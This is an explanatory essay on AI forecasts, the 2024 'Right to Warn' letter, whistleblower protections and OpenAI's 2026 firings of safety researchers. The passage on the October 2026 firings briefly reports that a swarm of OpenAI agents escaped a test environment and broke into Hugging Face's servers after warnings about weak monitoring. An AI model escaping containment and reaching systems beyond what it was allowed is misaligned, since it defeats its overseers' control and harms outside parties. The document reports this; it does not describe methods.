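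Kokotajlo has since made forecasting his main work, as executive director of the AI Futures Project. Lawfare recently interviewed him about the group's *AI 2040: Plan A*, a proposal for delaying superintelligence. The group is best known for *AI 2027*, a scenario by Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues (2025). His later estimates appear in the group's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) and in a podcast summary by Patel (2026), *AI researchers debate what we should do next*.

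| Date of forecast | Kokotajlo's estimate |
|---|---|
| June 2024 | 50% chance of AGI by 2027 |
| April 2025 | 2027 the most likely single year for AGI, with a somewhat later median |
| Around the start of 2026 | Median of late 2029 for an "automated coder" |
| About three months later | Median of mid-2028 for an automated coder |
| November 2026 | More than 50% chance of AI more competent than any human expert before 2029 |

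The rows do not all measure the same thing. An automated coder is an AI so useful that a leading AI company would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI for software. Such an AI could arrive well before one that can do every other kind of intellectual work.

Kokotajlo's estimates lengthened during 2025, as the Irish Examiner reported in *AI expert delays timeline for its possible destruction of humanity*. He and his co-authors then expected AI to code autonomously in the early 2030s and superintelligence to arrive in 2034. "Things seem to be going somewhat slower than the AI 2027 scenario," Kokotajlo wrote. In 2026 his estimates shortened again, and by late November, according to Patel, he expected superintelligence in 2027. That is roughly the date he gave Roose, but for a more demanding milestone. Ege Erdil, who debated him on the podcast, put the chance of AI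 surpassing any human expert before 2029 at about 20%.

These newer figures all concern timing, so the 70% chance of catastrophe is best read as Kokotajlo's view in June 2024. It is also too early to judge his AGI forecast. He gave even odds that 2027 would end without AGI, so that outcome would be very weak evidence about his skill as a forecaster.

### Farrow and Marantz on *Hard Fork*, and Roose's book

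When Farrow and Marantz joined *Hard Fork* in April 2026, much of the conversation was about whether people could trust Altman. According to the transcript in StationLM's *Anthropic’s Cybersecurity Shock Wave* (2026), Farrow described an "extraordinary preponderance" of people who complained, after dealing with Altman, that he lied repeatedly about things big and small. The reporters acknowledged that they had no single conclusive piece of evidence and that their case rested on an accumulation of smaller incidents. One of these, Altman's reported silence about India, could be an oversight on its own, but it looks worse beside Toner's claim that he misstated what the safety committee had approved.

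Farrow and Marantz also gave some support to Newton's May 2024 complaint that the old board had damaged its cause by refusing to explain itself. Prominent investors told them that they had given Altman the benefit of the doubt in November 2023, when there was very little clear information. Some now said they might not have done so had they known more. The outside investigation that followed the firing did not provide the missing information. OpenAI published a press release of about 800 words, and Farrow and Marantz found that the investigators had never written a report.

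The hosts questioned the case against Altman. One argued that Altman had many thoughtful admirers, who tended to defend him in private while his critics spoke in public. The reporters themselves said that intermediaries for Elon Musk, a competitor, were circulating unsubstantiated material about Altman. Marantz and Roose both disclosed that they are friends.

In the passages of the New Yorker investigation that Mowshowitz quotes, four people who worked on or closely with the Superalignment team put its share of OpenAI's computing power at 1–2%. A researcher on the team said most of this was on the oldest cluster, with the worst chips. Leike complained to Murati, who reportedly told him to stop pressing because the commitment had never been realistic. OpenAI disputes that it reserved better hardware for work that made money.

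Murati's reported answer is some of the best evidence so far on whether OpenAI's executives meant their public pledge. It suggests that at least one of them came to believe the company could never have kept it. It does not show whether she believed this when OpenAI made the pledge, or whether Altman did. Leike, who had the most reason to feel misled, called the project "a pretty effective retention tool".

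Roose returned to the wider subject in *The AGI Chronicles*, his October 2026 book about the race to build superintelligence. NPR's *Kevin Roose on the quasi-religious pursuit of artificial general intelligence* (2026) describes one of its themes as the fight among technology executives, at least a decade old, over whether AI could escape human control. OpenAI had a version of this fight well before 2024. According to The New Yorker, Dario Amodei gave Altman a ranked list of safety demands while the company was negotiating a deal with Microsoft, and later found that the contract undercut the top demand. Amodei and several colleagues left in 2020 to found Anthropic.

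## The "right to warn" letter and the dispute over it

On 4 June 2024, the day Roose's article about OpenAI appeared, Kokotajlo and twelve others published *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence*. Unlike the article, the letter addressed every company building advanced AI, and it mentions OpenAI only beside the signatures. The signatories wanted these companies to let current and former employees raise concerns about risk with outsiders, and to promise not to retaliate.

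### The argument and the four principles

The signatories wrote that AI companies know much more than outsiders about what their systems can do, how well their safeguards work and how serious various risks are, but have only weak obligations to share some of this with governments and none to share it with civil society. They did not trust every company to share it voluntarily, because all of them have strong financial incentives to avoid oversight. They also doubted that "bespoke structures of corporate governance" could change this. OpenAI had the best-known structure of that kind, a nonprofit board whose attempt to remove Altman had collapsed within days.

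The signatories argued that without effective government oversight, current and former employees are among the few people who can hold the companies to account. But broad confidentiality agreements allowed employees to raise concerns only with the company, which might itself be failing to deal with the problem. Ordinary whistleblower protections were not enough, because they focus on illegal activity and many of the risks were not yet regulated.

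This legal gap does not arise with accounting fraud, which an employee can report as a crime. But someone who knew that Microsoft had tested GPT-4 in India without the safety board's approval would have had no obvious crime to report, even though the company had bypassed an agreed review.

Lessig made the same case in an article for CNN, which Zvi Mowshowitz summarises in his newsletter, thezvi. Lessig urged OpenAI and its competitors to adopt the letter's principles. He was representing Kokotajlo and ten other OpenAI employees, and the letter also had eleven OpenAI signatories. *Larry Lessig on the Right to Warn of AI Dangers* (Frazier, Lessig and Patja, 2024) also discusses how far such a right should extend. Mowshowitz added that safety regulation would be useful even if governments enforced it badly, because employees could then report a danger as a violation.

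Jacob Hilton, one of the signatories, gave an example of what an employee might need to report. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework describes how the company will test its models for severe dangers. Hilton thought it was well drafted, but commercial pressure could leave the responsible team too little time to do the work properly. Outsiders would have no good way to find out, and an employee who noticed could turn only to OpenAI.

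The letter asked companies to commit to four principles:

1. They will not prohibit criticism about risk, or punish it by interfering with anyone's vested equity.
2. They will provide a verifiably anonymous way for current and former employees to report concerns to the board, to regulators and to an independent organisation with relevant expertise.
3. They will support open criticism, and let employees raise concerns with the public or any of those bodies, as long as trade secrets and other intellectual property stay protected.
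4. They will not retaliate against employees who publicly share confidential information about risks after other processes have failed.

The fourth principle caused most of the argument. The signatories accepted that nobody should release confidential information unnecessarily. If a company had an adequate anonymous process, employees would have to use it first and could go public only if it failed. Without such a process, they would remain free to go straight to the public. The process would have to reach regulators and an independent organisation as well as management. But the letter does not specify who decides whether a process is adequate or has failed.

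### Who signed

| Signatories | Named | Anonymous |
|---|---|---|
| Former OpenAI employees | 5 | 2 |
| Current OpenAI employees | 0 | 4 |
| Former Google DeepMind employees | 1 | 0 |
| Current Google DeepMind employees | 1 | 0 |

Thirteen people signed the letter, 11 of them from OpenAI, but Roose's article describes a group of nine current and former OpenAI employees. Roose may have left out the two anonymous former employees, since the five named former employees and the four anonymous current ones add up to nine. Two people may also have signed after he finished reporting.

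The four current OpenAI employees who signed the letter did so anonymously. Some signatories wrote that they feared retaliation, and the exit agreements had given them good reason to. Four people are a small part of OpenAI's staff, so the letter shows that some dissent existed inside the company but not how common it was. Prominent AI scientists Yoshua Bengio, Geoffrey Hinton and Stuart Russell endorsed the letter.

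Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind was the only current employee of one of the companies to sign the letter by name. He wrote that he had nothing to warn about at his current or former employers, and no specific criticism of how they treated whistleblowers. He signed because he thought any company trying to build AGI "must prove itself worthy of public trust", and wanted to show that the demand was not only about OpenAI.

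In a PBS NewsHour segment the next day, Bennett and Hudgins introduced the letter as a warning about OpenAI and its rivals, but the discussion was mostly about OpenAI. The guest, NPR's Bobby Allyn, had spoken to one of the employees behind the letter and relayed the complaint that OpenAI was pursuing profit and market share too aggressively. That complaint is not in the letter, and the letter's demands could be reasonable even if OpenAI was behaving well.

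### Newton's doubts

On the day the letter came out, Newton wrote in his Platformer column that readers hoping for dramatic allegations would probably be disappointed. He counted only one specific complaint from Kokotajlo in Roose's article, the one about Bing, and noted that Microsoft denied it. He also thought the letter had "surprisingly little to say" about what safe development would look like in practice, and that people who sign such letters fail to connect their general fears to particular products and decisions.

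Newton was right that the allegations were few, although he left out Kokotajlo's conversation with Altman and Kokotajlo's criticism of the safety board. He also described the Bing claim a little differently from Roose, as being about a release without proper testing, whereas Kokotajlo had alleged a test without the board's approval. The column appeared three days before Newton had the chance to question Kokotajlo on *Hard Fork*, and he could not have known that Microsoft's denial would turn out to be wrong about the model.

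His explanation for the thin evidence was that the signatories' agreements with their employers forbade them to reveal more. That may well be true, but an outsider cannot tell whether the signatories are keeping an alarming secret. This is a good argument for the second principle, because a regulator or an independent organisation could hear the details in confidence and check them.

The charge of vagueness seems less fair to the letter, which was about who may speak and to whom. Newton got more from a 165-page paper on the path to superintelligence that Aschenbrenner published the same day, though he called its hypotheses untestable for now. Despite his complaints, he came away from it thinking that companies should prioritise research on controlling AI and that current and former employees should be able to talk about the risks they see, which was the letter's main demand.

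Newton also recognised the pattern from his reporting on Meta, Google and Twitter. A company hires idealistic people to build safeguards, then loses interest in their work and gradually cuts their funding. Some of them speak out, and the company breaks up the team while announcing that the team's work is now everyone's responsibility. The end of the Superalignment team closely fits this pattern.

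### Achiam's objection

Joshua Achiam, a researcher at OpenAI, agreed that whistleblower protections must exist in some form but told the signatories that the letter was a serious error. He argued that disclosing confidential information from a leading AI company could itself be dangerous, even with good intentions. He thought the fourth principle would give safety staff "carte blanche" to disclose whatever they judged necessary, and that a policy covering discussions of risk without confidential material would have been enough.

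Achiam also worried about trust. He said people at AI companies had always been free to talk about catastrophe in public, with their leaders' support, as long as they kept confidential information to themselves. If safety researchers reserved the right to break that rule, he argued, product teams would stop inviting them to sensitive meetings, and the researchers would have less influence over launches.

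Achiam's phrase "carte blanche" overstates what the signatories asked for, because they accepted that employees should go through an adequate process first. But OpenAI had no process in June 2024 that clearly met the letter's standard. If it had adopted only the fourth principle that week, employees could have gone directly to the public with any confidential information they considered relevant to risk. Achiam's description was therefore more accurate in the short term than in the long term. Mowshowitz, who cites arguments by the signatories William Saunders and Daniel Ziegler, thought the purpose was to get companies to create a process that people would actually use, and that OpenAI, at least, was unlikely to create one unless it faced consequences for not doing so.

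Amanda Askell, who worked at Anthropic, disagreed with Achiam about trust. She said colleagues had brought her into launch discussions knowing she might delay or stop the launch, because they did not want to go ahead if there was a serious concern and they trusted her to be reasonable. Her account is good evidence that safety staff can object internally and still be included in launch discussions, but it does not address Achiam's worry about people who might disclose confidential details afterwards.

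His claim that employees were free to discuss risk also needs qualifying. OpenAI may have tolerated talk about AI catastrophe in general, but until two weeks earlier its exit agreements had barred departing staff from criticising the company. Hilton said the agreements people signed when they joined had also let OpenAI take the vested equity of anyone it fired for breaching confidentiality. The company had recently withdrawn that clause too, and Hilton gave it credit, but employees could still fear being fired and sued.

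Aschenbrenner's account suggests that even internal complaints could be risky. He said that after a major security incident he gave the board a memo about OpenAI's weak defences against espionage, and that HR then issued him a formal warning. OpenAI later fired him over a document he had shared with outside researchers. He said that he had removed the confidential information from it, and that OpenAI told him the memo was why it fired him rather than giving him another warning. Mowshowitz had seen no denial from the company more than a week later, but this is still only Aschenbrenner's account. If it is accurate, an employee was disciplined for going to the board, which is the first place the letter proposes sending concerns.

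Mowshowitz supported the first three principles but thought the fourth went too far. He would rather have employees break the rules in a true emergency and accept the consequences, though he thought it highly reasonable to ask companies not to sue them. Kokotajlo was prepared to give up most of his family's wealth, but few people are willing to make that kind of sacrifice, and a safety system should not depend on finding someone who is.

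### Company policies and whistleblower law since 2024

OpenAI responded to the letter by citing its anonymous "integrity hotline" and its new Safety and Security Committee, according to Axios' *OpenAI insiders' call* (2024). These covered part of the letter's second principle, but as OpenAI described them, neither gave employees a route to a regulator or an independent organisation. Google declined to comment. Askell said Anthropic had an anonymous hotline for concerns about compliance with its own safety policy.

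OpenAI had already promised in May to drop the nondisparagement clause, so that change can't be credited to the letter. In *AGI Lab Transparency Requirements & Whistleblower Protections*, a late 2024 episode of the podcast The Cognitive Revolution, Kokotajlo said that as far as he could tell, the standard exit papers no longer contained such a clause.

Kokotajlo was on the podcast with Dean Ball, a prominent critic of SB 1047, the California bill that would have protected AI whistleblowers had Governor Gavin Newsom not vetoed it. Despite Ball's criticism of the bill, the two had agreed on a proposal for similar whistleblower protections, along with three requirements for companies to publish more about their models. This suggests that protecting whistleblowers was one of the less divisive parts of AI regulation. The idea also predates the letter, since SB 1047 was before the legislature when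 Roose and Newton discussed the bill on 31 May.

California passed a narrower law, SB 53, in 2025. According to *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try* (Sayidali, Ganz and Koch, 2026), it protects safety disclosures only if they concern "catastrophic" risks, meaning more than 50 deaths or injuries or $1 billion in damage. *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections* (Winshell, 2025) reports that late amendments also reduced the number of people who qualify. The law addresses the letter's complaint that employees could report only illegal acts, but an employee who wanted to report the India test, where the known harm was abusive messages, would have struggled to meet its threshold.

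The proposed federal AI Whistleblower Protection Act would go further. Grassley, who had written to Altman about the exit agreements, introduced it in May 2025. It would protect people working at AI companies who report a "substantial and specific" danger to public health, public safety or national security, even if no one has broken the law. Federal law has applied that standard to government employees for decades. In June 2026, Grassley and the Democratic senator Chris Coons proposed nearly identical protections, extended to contractors, as an amendment to the annual defence bill. A broader draft, the Great American AI Act, also includes whistleblower provisions.

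The federal protections were still proposals when Sayidali and colleagues wrote in August 2026, and the Grassley bill will lapse unless Congress passes it before its term ends in January 2027. They cite the letter as an early statement of the problem, not as the cause of the bill. Even if the bill passes, retaliation may be hard to prove. In January 2026, OpenAI fired a senior safety executive who had objected to a product launch. The company said it fired her for sexual discrimination against a male employee, which she denies. Sayidali and colleagues argue that almost nobody in her position could prove the real reason they were fired.

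### The firings of October 2026

The same problem came up again in autumn 2026. That July, a swarm of OpenAI's agents escaped from a test environment and broke into the servers of Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. OpenAI asked METR to investigate. On 1 October, The Wall Street Journal reported that OpenAI had fired three members of its safety staff, Tomek Korbak, Mikita Balesni and Jasmine Wang. Forlini (2026) reports in *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members* that Korbak and Balesni had worked on the company's own investigation of the break-in, and that Korbak was METR's technical contact.

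All three have given the reasons they say they heard from OpenAI:

- Korbak said the company told him, verbally and not in writing, that it was because of how he had communicated with METR. "Talking to METR was my job," he wrote.
- Balesni said OpenAI told him it no longer trusted him because he spoke too much to outside safety organisations, according to Koch (2026), in *The White House wants AI companies to police themselves*.
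- Wang said the reason was that she had accessed an executive's email. OpenAI had given her the access for recruiting work, and she said she had asked the IT department to remove it. She told people at the company within minutes of opening a message by accident.

On 8 October they published a joint letter denying that they had leaked concerns about OpenAI's Astra model to a news outlet or acted improperly in dealing with METR. They worried that OpenAI would use the firings to justify restricting outside auditors, and that colleagues were now afraid to speak. Balesni had taken care to remove sensitive details before sharing material, according to the letter, quoted in ABC News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026).

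OpenAI replied the next day that "a thorough investigation found they violated clear policies on handling sensitive information", as CBS News' *OpenAI defends firing AI safety researchers over alleged "breach of trust"* (2026) reports. The company said the firings "were not about safety concerns or speaking out". It also told Fortune that it had found a pattern of misconduct but did not disclose the specific violations.

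More of the company's suspicions came out later in the month, including a suspected leak of model designs to an outside expert, which the researchers deny (Free Press Journal, *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers Over Signal Chats*, 2026). OpenAI reportedly checked the researchers' personal phones and found disappearing messages turned on in Signal chats with Ryan Greenblatt, then a researcher at Redwood Research (Constantin, *OpenAI whistleblowers and 'a slew of cybersecurity incidents'*, 2026). The company had reason to worry about security, because the firings followed the arrest of an OpenAI engineer accused of bugging an executive meeting room. But disappearing messages prove very little, since many people use them for privacy and they make it harder to establish afterwards what anyone shared.

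The 2024 letter would not settle this dispute even if OpenAI had adopted its principles. The third principle would protect the researchers if they discussed safety without revealing secrets, but none of the four would protect them if they passed on model designs for reasons unrelated to risk. Nobody outside OpenAI can tell which happened, because the company has not published its evidence. Koch, who helps AI whistleblowers and so is not neutral, concludes more broadly that companies cannot police themselves. OpenAI had just signed a White House accord committing it to work with an independent auditor or evaluator when it fired the person who dealt with one.

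On 29 October, twenty House Democrats led by Greg Casar asked Altman to promise not to fire employees who share safety information. Their letter cited a New York Times report that two OpenAI employees had warned executives, months before the Hugging Face break-in, that the company was not properly monitoring its newest models during testing. The executives reportedly answered that testing had to move fast for the models to ship on time. The lawmakers wrote that OpenAI did not mention these warnings when it replied to an earlier letter from Casar in August. If the report is right, it illustrates the 2024 signatories' concern much better than anything they could cite themselves, because employees saw a danger early and Congress did not learn of their warnings from the company. The lawmakers asked for answers by 13 November, but OpenAI does not appear to have published any.
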